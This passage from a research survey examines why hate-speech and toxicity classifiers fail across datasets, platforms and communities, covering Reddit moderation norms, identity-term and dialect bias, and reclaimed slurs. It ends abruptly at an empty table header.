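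The effect of sampling is harder to separate from other differences between datasets. Hate speech is so rare that researchers seldom label random posts, and Shahi and Majchrzak describe many datasets built by searching for keywords or hashtags, mostly on Twitter. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, drew 25,000 tweets containing terms from a list of hate-speech phrases. A majority of raters called only 5% of them hate speech. Such data gives a classifier many useful examples of harmless or merely offensive uses of the listed words, but no examples of hate speech that avoids them. The Waseem and Hovy search terms brought in many tweets about women in sport, so a classifier could learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of sexism.

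Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that these biases were clearest in datasets built by focused searches, and that datasets with more implicit abuse suffered more. Yin and Zubiaga report that three of the less biased datasets gave F1 scores above 70% when models were trained on one and tested on another, but about 60% or less when the training or test dataset came from outside the group. Those three datasets also contain more explicit abuse, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from the sampling.

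Studies do not agree on which properties make a training set transfer well. Yin and Zubiaga report that when Swamy and colleagues tested BERT models across four datasets, macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. Models transferred well between two datasets built with similar search terms. Swamy and colleagues thought that a larger share of abusive posts made a dataset better for training, but two of the datasets that did best in the tests by Wiegand and colleagues had the smallest shares.

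### When classifiers did transfer between platforms

An earlier experiment, *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017), had produced much better results without human labels. The researchers took comments from three subreddits devoted to contempt for Black people, fat people and women, and treated every comment there as hateful. For each target, they trained a classifier to distinguish these comments from random Reddit comments. They then applied the classifiers to similar communities on Voat, a Reddit competitor, and to independent web forums.

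| Target | F1 on Reddit | F1 on Voat | F1 on a web forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fat people | 0.77 | 0.79 | – |
| Women | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

These figures are for the hateful class alone. Changing the platform had little effect on performance, while changing the target of the hate lowered it substantially. A classifier trained on one hateful subreddit and tested on another had an F1 between 0.32 and 0.51, even though the platform and the labelling rule were the same. This suggests that some failures blamed on a new platform may come from a new target.

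The test was easier than the ones described above, though, because the Voat communities had the same names as the Reddit ones and the researchers chose Voat because it attracted similar users. A classifier could also do well by recognising a community's subject, whether or not a particular comment was hateful. Saleem and colleagues partly answered this objection by having classifiers separate hateful subreddits from support groups for the same targets, which share much of their vocabulary. The F1 scores were again about 0.8. But on the forum hostile to women, a classifier trained on comments selected by keyword did slightly better than the community-based one, with an F1 of 0.78.

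Hateful comments also made up half of the test sets. On Voat, the classifier for anti-Black comments wrongly flagged about 11% of the other comments. At that rate, on a site where one comment in a thousand is hateful, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. The method therefore seems better suited to finding similar communities on another forum than to finding individual hateful comments on a general forum.

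### Tweets that nobody searched for

Training on one keyword-built dataset and testing on another may still miss problems that both share. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this with their random sample, which has 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They tested popular open-source classifiers, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two language models that they simply asked whether a tweet was hateful.

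The models whose average precision fell from 40% on academic datasets to 9.4% on random tweets had scored 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test known weaknesses of classifiers. Even 9.4% is far above chance, because a random ranking would score about 0.7%, the share of tweets that are hateful. But in most of the languages and countries, moderators who reviewed the top-scoring 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate. To catch more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English means 5.1 million a day.

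The drop varied widely. Perspective's average precision fell from 58.9% to 10.1% in English, but only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French. Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was better where the targets of hate in existing datasets matched those in their random tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Political hate, for example, was more common in two-thirds of their samples than in the academic datasets, and the classifiers missed it disproportionately often. Having more labelled data was not associated with better detection.

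This fits the failures between targets on Reddit, but the evidence is only a correlation across twelve samples. Some samples contained very few hateful tweets, such as Kenya's with 31, compared with 430 in India's. Average precision also tends to rise with the base rate, so part of India's high score of 42.9% may be due to its larger share of hateful tweets.

In Nigeria, a classifier developed for Nigerian tweets reached 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The local classifier's training data included Nigerian English, and the annotation guidelines for the test were partly based on the same definition of hate as its training labels. Both advantages probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

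### Large language models

Tonneau and colleagues tested two large language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters. Their average precisions on random English tweets were 4.6% and 3.5%, less than half of Perspective's, even though large language models are trained on far more kinds of text than any hate-speech dataset contains. The researchers used a single prompt and small models from 2024, so little can be inferred from these results about how the much larger models of 2026 would perform.

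Size does seem to help when researchers train the models for the task. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) adapted embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and found that larger ones transferred better between datasets of implicit hate. When the researchers left the largest model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the score fell by less than two points on the original dataset but by up to seven on others. Testing only on the original dataset would therefore have shown little benefit from adapting the model itself. An instruction-tuned language model, tested for comparison, had a macro F1 of 64% on one unfamiliar dataset and 71% on another.

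*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) notes that prompting alone has not consistently beaten older methods. The researchers therefore trained a language model on instructions built from many English hate-speech datasets. In tests that included unfamiliar domains and other languages, this model matched and often outperformed the best systems based on smaller models such as BERT.

Other researchers use language models to produce the training data. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), a small Llama model trained on human labels had a macro F1 between 52% and 63% on six datasets. Adding labels from an ensemble of language models raised it on all six, to between 57% and 70%. The lowest of these scores, 57%, was on a dataset about a US election. Accuracy there was 85%, and a gap this large usually means that a classifier does well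 mainly on the most common class.

*PersonaHate* (2026) trains classifiers on hate speech that language models wrote while imitating different personas. The best classifier had an F1 above 70% on three of four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks define their labels differently. But one of the four also consists of text generated by language models, and another is the 2017 collection of tweets found by keyword. Good scores on these two don't show how well the classifiers would do on a random day's tweets, where hate is much rarer and often contains none of the words that researchers search for.

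## Reddit: the same comment under different community rules

Most of the labels in the datasets above came from raters whom researchers recruited, but Reddit's communities supply their own. The site has more than a million subreddits, and volunteer moderators in each remove comments that break its written rules or unwritten norms. *The Internet’s Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) used 2.8 million of these removals to work out which norms most subreddits share and which belong to only a few.

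### A hundred classifiers and one pile of comments

The researchers recorded comments as users posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They kept the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that were still online.

They then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments. Each classifier predicted whether its subreddit's moderators would have removed a comment if it had been posted there. If at least 96 predicted removal, the researchers took the comment as evidence of a macro norm, one that nearly all of Reddit shares.

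To find norms with a narrower reach, the researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. This produced six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits, and left four subreddits that matched no others. For each group, the researchers selected comments that the group's own classifiers would remove and most others would keep. Three people read samples of these comments, sorted by topic, and named the norm that each topic seemed to break. In total, the study found 8 macro norms, 21 meso norms (shared by a group) and 15 micro norms (specific to one subreddit).

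| Level | What moderators remove | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Personal attacks, racist and homophobic slurs, abuse of moderators | Nearly all 100 subreddits |
| Meso | Jokes and personal reactions | A group of 22 that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians |
| Meso | Comments that only say thank you | Two groups with 21 members, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/gifs |
| Micro | Explanations based on school-level science | r/askscience |
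| Micro | Arguing with the author of a post | r/creepyPMs, a support forum |

Most of the macro norms concern insults, slurs or other hostile remarks, so a toxicity classifier from another website has a reasonable chance of detecting violations. It is very unlikely to detect violations of many of the other norms. For example, moderators in some subreddits remove comments like "Thank you so much for sharing this", perhaps because they add nothing for other readers, but such comments should get a toxicity score near zero on any site.

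*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used a looser cut-off of 85 subreddits, also identified eight macro norms, and labelled more than 40,000 removed comments by the norm they broke.

The three levels come from predictions, however, and the classifiers were not very accurate. Their average F1 was 71.4% on data in which half the comments had been removed, where flagging every comment would score 66.7%. Agreement among 96 classifiers is stronger evidence than any single prediction, but they could all make the same mistake if they had all learned to react to swearwords.

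Predictions that a subreddit would keep a comment are less reliable still. The norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants was classed as meso because only r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool appeared to enforce it. One example, a complaint that "the country has to import rubbish from other countries", contains no slur or swearword. The classifiers for the other 97 subreddits may have missed the hostility, just as those in the previous section often missed implicit hate. A classifier also can't learn a norm that nobody in its subreddit has broken. The result therefore doesn't show that moderators elsewhere allow such comments.

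### Crossmod: asking other subreddits' classifiers

*Crossmod* (2019) turned this collection of classifiers into a moderation tool. Its designers first interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about their existing tools. The system runs many classifiers on a new comment and combines their predictions, so a subreddit can benefit from decisions that moderators made elsewhere. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) reports that Crossmod uses 100 classifiers for single subreddits and eight for site-wide norms, but none for groups of similar subreddits.

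The designers tested Crossmod in a simulation of two subreddits with over ten million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed comments it had scored. Its accuracy was 86%, and it found over 87.5% of the comments the moderators would remove. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, but 98.3% of the flagged comments were still online.

These figures probably overstate how well Crossmod would do on an ordinary mix of comments. If they all describe the same comments, moderators would have removed at least four-fifths of them, and Crossmod wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the rest. At that error rate, most of its flags would be wrong in a subreddit where moderators would remove only one comment in twenty. Still, the test shows that classifiers trained on many communities can find comments that a subreddit's own moderators overlooked but would want to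 remove.

### Phrase scores for each subreddit

Crossmod's predictions don't show what a subreddit objects to. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this from the removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected. They trained a separate model for each subreddit. During training, they split each comment at random into two pieces, had the model score each piece separately, and added the two scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. Because the model had learned to score fragments, it could then estimate from a single phrase how likely moderators were to remove a comment containing it.

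They repeated this for thousands of phrases in 60 subreddits. The result is a table with a row for each phrase and a column for each community, of which this is a small part:

| Phrase | r/politics | r/Games | r/history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| "Asian man" | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| "holy shit" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| "Tesla" | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

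In 2016, r/politics users accused each other of being Russian spies, which explains the high score for "Russian". In r/Games, place names such as "Utah" had unusually high scores, apparently because the moderators were strict about staying on topic. In r/fantasyfootball, "thinking about starting" was a strong sign of removal. People tend to use the phrase when they ask for advice about their own team, and the subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team.

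Kim and colleagues also grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits, and compared the groups that looked like personal attacks. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had the highest average score, 0.84, followed by obscene commands at 0.81. Remarks questioning someone's competence, such as "you have no idea", averaged 0.56. Some communities departed from this order. One subreddit had a much lower score than others for phrases the researchers called boundary-crossing advice, possibly because its members come for advice. Another was lenient towards phrases that address the reader directly.

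The evidence for these finer tolerances is weak. The groups overlapped heavily, and a language model named them. The phrases under boundary-crossing advice include "keep your" and "let it go", which are not clearly attacks on their own. A low score for these phrases may reflect what a subreddit discusses rather than how much rude advice it tolerates.

Such a model can go wrong on comments that contain the word "mod". Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 subreddit classifiers flagged all 50. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word. The researchers took this as support for the idea that many communities tolerate little discussion of moderators at all. But moderators had removed half of all comments in the dataset, compared with about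 5% on Reddit. Correcting for this with the base-rate formula from the first section lowers 90% to about 32%. That is still high, but at that rate moderators would leave most such comments up.

### When a toxic phrase is a compliment

Moderators describe similar problems with general toxicity scores. *Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) presents Needle, a tool that shows moderators the Perspective scores of comments in their subreddit. Ten moderators tried it on two days of their community's discussions, and six said the community's language made automatic toxicity detection harder. A moderator of a gaming subreddit said "toxic" phrases can be praise there. A losing player might write "you're disgusting, uninstall the game" to congratulate the winner (an invented example). A sports moderator mentioned emotional talk about matches, and a moderator of a subreddit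 for a television show mentioned comments about fictional events.

These are cases of concept shift, though ten interviews are too few to establish how often they occur. Eight of the ten moderators still found the toxicity features useful, and one described them as a second opinion. Needle also displays the distribution of scores in a subreddit, so moderators can set their own threshold. Liu and colleagues point out that a score of 0.7 may be normal in one community and a problem in another.

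### The errors that a text-only classifier cannot avoid

Concept shift causes more errors when communities disagree more often. Suppose communities A and B judge the same 1,000 comments and disagree on 120. A classifier that sees only the text and uses one threshold for both communities gives each comment a single verdict, so its verdict on each disputed comment is wrong for one of them. It therefore makes at least 120 errors, even if it classifies the other 880 comments correctly.

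Either verdict on a disputed comment is wrong for one of the two communities. The classifier will therefore make at least 120 errors across their 2,000 decisions, so its average accuracy can't exceed 94%. A developer can choose which community bears the errors, but at least one will have 60 or more. Choosing verdicts at random doesn't reduce the total.

The proof assumes that each community's decision is correct for that community, and that each comment counts once in each. On a real site, a disputed comment may be common in A and rare in B, so a classifier that follows A will make fewer errors per comment posted. The text may also reveal the community. A comment about a basketball player's free throws probably comes from r/nba, and a classifier can learn r/nba's norms for such comments without a community label. The limit matters most for short, general remarks that people post everywhere.

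One way to use knowledge of the community is to give each its own threshold. This can eliminate all 120 errors if B is simply stricter, removing everything A removes and 120 comments more. But if A alone would remove 80 of the disputed comments and B alone would remove the other 40, at least 40 errors remain. To get any pair of comments from the two sets right in A, the classifier must score the one A would remove above the one B would remove, and to get them right in B, it must do the reverse. At least one comment in every such pair therefore produces an error. This is possible only if every comment in one of the two sets produces an error, and the smaller set has 40 comments.

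The phrase scores suggest that communities differ in this way. In r/politics, "Russian" was a stronger sign of removal than "Asian man", while in r/Games it was the other way round. A single score cannot reproduce both orders, even with a different threshold for each community.

If the classifier receives the community's name along with the text, or if each community has its own classifier, the same comment can get different verdicts in different communities. The minimum error then falls to zero, though the classifier still has to learn each community's standards. Kim and colleagues measured the benefit with BERT, using AUC, the probability that a removed comment scores higher than one that moderators kept. One model trained on comments from 60 subreddits together had an AUC of 0.80, while separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.90. Part of the gap may arise because the shared model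 had no training comments from many of the 97 subreddits in the test.

Voting on comments also differs between communities. Khare and colleagues studied 305,217 comments about conflicts between India and Pakistan in ten subreddits, and counted those that Reddit marks as controversial because they attract many votes both for and against. The share was 11.7% in general-audience subreddits and 4.7% in India-aligned ones, a 2.5-fold difference. Comments that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher were only 1.1 times as likely to be controversial as the rest. This suggests that a toxicity score is a poor guide to which comments will divide a community. It doesn't show which comments moderators would remove, because a divided vote doesn't mean that a comment breaks a rule.

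### Giving a language model the rules

Training each subreddit's classifier requires thousands of past removals, which a small or new community doesn't have. A language model could in principle use the community's rules instead. Kim and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT on 100 comments from each of the 97 subreddits.

| Model and information | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no information about the subreddit | 0.56 | 0.59 |
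| ChatGPT, name of the subreddit | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BERT, trained on the subreddit's removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Giving ChatGPT just the subreddit's name helped considerably, probably because it had learned something about well-known subreddits in training. Adding the official rules didn't improve results further on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because most violations are things ChatGPT already recognises as unacceptable, such as incivility and spam, and because the written rules often don't show how moderators apply them.

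The test put the prompt with the rules at a slight disadvantage, though, because it asked whether a text was prohibited, while the prompt with the name asked whether moderators would remove it. These questions can have different answers. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers collected the rules through Reddit's official interface, so some rules may be newer than the decisions they are supposed to explain.

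The average also hides communities where the rules did help. In r/fantasyfootball, F1 rose from 0.32 with the name to 0.48 with the rules, and in r/Games from 0.57 to 0.70. Both subreddits have norms that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. Even there, the models trained on past removals did much better, at 0.82 and 0.85. (Llama Guard 2, a guard model meant for checking chatbot conversations, had an average F1 of only 0.18 across the 97 subreddits.)

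How a model processes the rules may also matter. *Asking For It* (2025) treats the task as information extraction and models the relationship between a comment and the community's full set of rules. It notes that earlier systems usually checked a comment against one rule or category at a time, which takes a lot of computing power. Part of its data comes from Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit that publishes both its rules and its moderators' decisions. This public record makes it easier to test whether a model found the rule that moderators enforced.

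Reddit has since adopted the idea in an optional tool called Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether posts and comments violate the "intent" of a subreddit's rules (Android Authority, 2026). Moderators decide whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Reddit tested the tool in over 700 communities and plans a wider release later in 2026. The number of communities doesn't measure how often the tool agrees with their moderators. If it relies on written rules alone, the results from *Decoding the Rule Book* give some reason to doubt that it agrees with them reliably, although today's models are much stronger than those Kim and colleagues likely used.

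### Are removals good labels?

All these studies treat a removal as evidence of what a community wants. One objection is that moderators never see most of what people post. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020–2021 broke macro norms. Moderators removed only one in twenty of these in 2016 and one in ten in 2020.

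Violations left online affect testing far more than training. At the 2016 rates, about 6% of the comments still online broke a macro norm, so about 6% of the training examples labeled harmless are mislabeled. Most classifiers can be trained despite these errors. But if a researcher used the removals to test a perfect classifier, one that flagged every violation and nothing else, 19 out of 20 of its flags would count as mistakes.

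The missing removals also follow a pattern. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove political provocation and misogynistic or vulgar comments. A classifier trained on removals could therefore learn to be more lenient towards misogyny than the moderators would be if they read every comment. The Crossmod test partly supports this, since its moderators wanted to remove nearly all of the flagged comments that were still online. The best remedy is to have moderators review a random sample of comments, including ones nobody has reported.

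Moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (2026) is about this disagreement on Reddit, and Liu and colleagues mention Venire, a tool that identifies reports on which a team is likely to disagree. In the example with 1,000 comments, if two moderators of community A would disagree on 50 of them, some of the 120 differences between A and B may depend on which moderator was on duty. The limit still holds for the recorded decisions, but telling the classifier which community it is judging would no longer be enough to eliminate every error. Measuring how much of the difference is between communities would require several moderators from each to judge the same comments.

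Many removals have nothing to do with insults. When moderators remove a comment, they often remove the replies as well, whatever they contain. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded over a million such replies, 23% of the removals they had collected. The researchers also could not separate human decisions from those of AutoModerator, a program that acts on word lists and other fixed rules that moderators write. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that this program saves moderators time but leaves them to fix its mistakes. A sports moderator told Liu and colleagues that when a discussion flares up, the team may add words related to its topic to AutoModerator. A classifier trained on removals from such a period could learn to treat the topic itself as forbidden.

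Even with the replies excluded, the three readers could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. They could not see the surrounding conversations, so some of these removals may have had good reasons that were not evident from the text alone.

Whether this objection matters depends on what the classifier is for. If it is meant to predict a subreddit's moderation decisions, its training data should include removals for jokes and off-topic remarks, because the moderators will want to remove such comments in future. But using the same removals as toxicity labels would teach the classifier that "thank you so much for sharing this" is toxic.

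## Identity terms, African-American English and reclaimed slurs

Whether a word is toxic can depend on who uses it. A word that is an insult from a stranger may be a self-description, ordinary dialect or a greeting between friends. Classifiers given only the text often score all of these uses as toxic, and the people they wrongly flag tend to belong to the groups that abusers target.

### "I am a gay man"

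Early versions of Jigsaw's Wikipedia classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced these errors to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Bayes' theorem converts these figures into the share of comments containing a given word that were toxic. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3 ÷ 0.5). The last column of the table gives this share for several identity terms (words that name a group). The shares are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

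| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

A classifier that labelled every Wikipedia comment containing "gay" as toxic would therefore be right more often than not, but the same rule would nearly always be wrong on a forum where gay people talk about their lives. Length made the problem worse, because toxic comments tended to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. A short sentence containing "gay" thus had two features typical of toxic comments.

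To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They assumed that encyclopaedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough text of each length to bring the toxic share down to that of the whole dataset.

They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". For each of 51 terms, they measured how far the false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the gaps. The total fell by 29%. When they added the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead, the total rose by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of text, not the extra data. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, falling from 0.960 to 0.959.

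Much of the bias remained, though, and the method works only for words that someone has thought to list. Dixon and colleagues also expected difficulty with words such as "white" and "black", which have many uses unrelated to identity.

Testing a classifier on each group separately can miss this kind of bias. In a simulation from the same paper, a model scored comments containing "short" higher than comments containing "tall", whether or not they were toxic. Within each group, it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 93% of the time. On the combined data, that figure fell to 79%, because many harmless "short" comments scored higher than toxic "tall" ones. A site that used one threshold for both groups would wrongly remove many more "short" comments than "tall" ones.

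The harm also depends on how the site uses the score. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the site instead deletes everything above a threshold, any of these comments that score above it are never published.

### How two studies measured dialect bias

African-American English (AAE) is a group of English dialects that have their own grammar and vocabulary and are spoken mainly by Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples that AAE speakers understand as harmless. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. It scored "What's up, bro!" at 0.07 and an equivalent greeting with the n-word at 0.90.

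Twitter datasets rarely record an author's race or dialect, so researchers have to infer it. Sap and colleagues used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from geotagged tweets and census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. The model estimates how closely the words in a new tweet resemble the language of each demographic group. Tweets that it associates with Black neighbourhoods also show the spellings and grammar that linguists have described in AAE.

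The model recognises AAE by its vocabulary, which includes some of the words that raters find offensive. It may therefore miss AAE tweets without those words, which are probably the ones that a toxicity classifier classifies most accurately. Also, many Black Americans don't write in AAE, and some people who do are not Black.

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the 2017 collection of tweets with listed hate-speech phrases and another on the Founta data, both described in the section on cross-dataset testing. The first labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English (language that the dialect model associates with white neighbourhoods). The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

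Overall accuracy would not have revealed the first of these gaps. On the phrase-list data, the classifier was more accurate for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), because it labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive and the raters had done much the same. The classifier got 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets wrong but only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so at most 12% of the AAE tweets can have been non-offensive.

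This also means the false positive rates depend on the raters. If the raters labeled harmless AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier did too, those errors count as correct classifications, and the actual false positive rate for AAE is higher than 46.3%.

The researchers then ran both classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, so this test didn't rely on the dialect model. The classifier trained on the phrase-list data gave tweets by Black authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. On tweets sorted by inferred dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. If the classifier reacts to dialect, the gap should be smaller between self-reported groups, because Black authors don't use AAE in every tweet.

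*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar gaps with more datasets and a simpler model. Besides the phrase-list and Founta data, it used the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a partly overlapping set that Waseem had activists label, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. It applied the same dialect model to whole accounts and kept users whose tweets resembled the language of one group by at least 80% on average. This gave 1.1 million black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. The table shows how often each classifier gave these tweets its most common abusive label.

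| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-list tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the percentages are not false positive rates. Black-aligned tweets might contain more of what the raters were asked to find. For example, 2.25% of them contained the n-word in the spelling common in AAE, compared with 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and 1.7% contained "bitch", compared with 0.5%.

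These two words can't explain most of the gap. Even if the phrase-list classifier flagged every tweet that contained either of them, they would account for at most about 3.5 of the 10.8 percentage points between the groups. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, in most cases the disparity shrank but did not disappear.

### How dialect bias gets into the data

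Part of the bias comes from the way researchers collect tweets. Both the phrase-list data and the Founta data drew on Hatebase, a public list of hate-speech terms. If a list includes words that are ordinary in AAE, the dataset will contain many AAE tweets but few without those words. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the Founta tweets by topic and found two topics that were especially common among the abusive ones, one of which was strongly associated with AAE. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat that topic and its vocabulary as signs of abuse, much as the Wikipedia classifier did with "gay".

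The raters are another source of bias. To test their influence, Sap and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets in each of three conditions. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its inferred dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

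| Information given to workers | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Inferred dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers themselves found a tweet offensive. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the workers' labels depended partly on information that a text-only classifier doesn't receive.

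The experiment doesn't establish which labels are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The judgement of people who use AAE would be a better standard. Better instructions also may not be enough to remove the bias from a dataset, because workers who knew the author's likely race still thought that 30% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. Some of those tweets probably were offensive, since the researchers had deliberately included tweets from every toxicity category.

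Dialect bias can also spread beyond moderation when developers use such classifiers to filter a language model's training data or to reward its answers.

### Reclaimed slurs and queer slang

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use to express closeness or pride. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by drag queens and by white nationalists. Some of the drag queens' accounts had higher average scores than the white nationalists' accounts. These averages don't show how many tweets Perspective got wrong, but they suggest that it responded more to rude words than to hostility. A white nationalist can describe an ethnic group as a threat without swearing, while drag queens may greet each other with insults.

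Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) measured false positives more directly in *SLAyiNG*. They collected sentences with queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and film and television subtitles, and kept 3,405 that annotators had judged harmless. The sentences contain more than 500 slang terms, only some of which are reclaimed slurs. A classifier that the developers of the Dolma training corpus use to filter out hate speech flagged 7.81% of the sentences, and a version of HateBERT from the ToxiGen project on implicit hate flagged 31.16%.

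A second test suggests that the Dolma classifier appears to handle queer slang better only because it is less sensitive. The test used 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

| Classifier | Harmful sentences found | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 29% | 6% |
| HateBERT (ToxiGen) | 80% | 31% |

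The Dolma classifier missed about seven in ten harmful sentences. A moderator who switched to it from HateBERT would silence many fewer harmless speakers but leave up much more abuse.

Reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some slang without slurs, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", scored just as high. Many of these terms come from drag communities with African-American and Latine roots, so bias against queer slang overlaps with bias against AAE. The researchers also mention a compliment derived from a misogynistic slur, which the classifiers probably scored according to its older sense.

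The 31.16% is not an estimate of how many posts by queer people HateBERT would flag. The researchers chose sentences to cover many terms, so a rare expression can count as much as a common one. They also left out sentences whose harmfulness was uncertain, and ordinary posts contain more of these.

One of the researchers assigned most of the "harmless" labels, with regular checks by three others. To validate the labels, 33 volunteers of various genders and sexualities labelled a sample covering 12% of the data. Their agreement with the main annotator, measured by Gwet's AC1 (where 1 is perfect agreement), was moderate to high on harm, at 0.66, but only 0.22 on whether the author belonged to the group in question.

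### Asking members of the group

If outsiders misread reclaimed slurs, members of the group could label the data instead. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether members would agree with each other, as this approach assumes. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur known as the f-word, and "bitch", which they call the b-word. Six to nine members of the Black, LGBTQIA+ or women's communities labelled each set.

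The annotators decided whether a slur was derogatory, whom it addressed, and in what sense, if any, the author had reclaimed it. They also decided whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author did not.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

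alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative alpha means annotators agreed less often than chance would predict. Values of 0.80 and above count as high.

The overall alphas were 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These match, to within rounding, the averages across all seven questions, including an optional one about secondary context on which agreement was close to zero. The answers about reporting are more relevant to a hate-speech classifier.

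| Slur | Alpha, author in the group | Alpha, author outside it | Would report, author in the group | Would report, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
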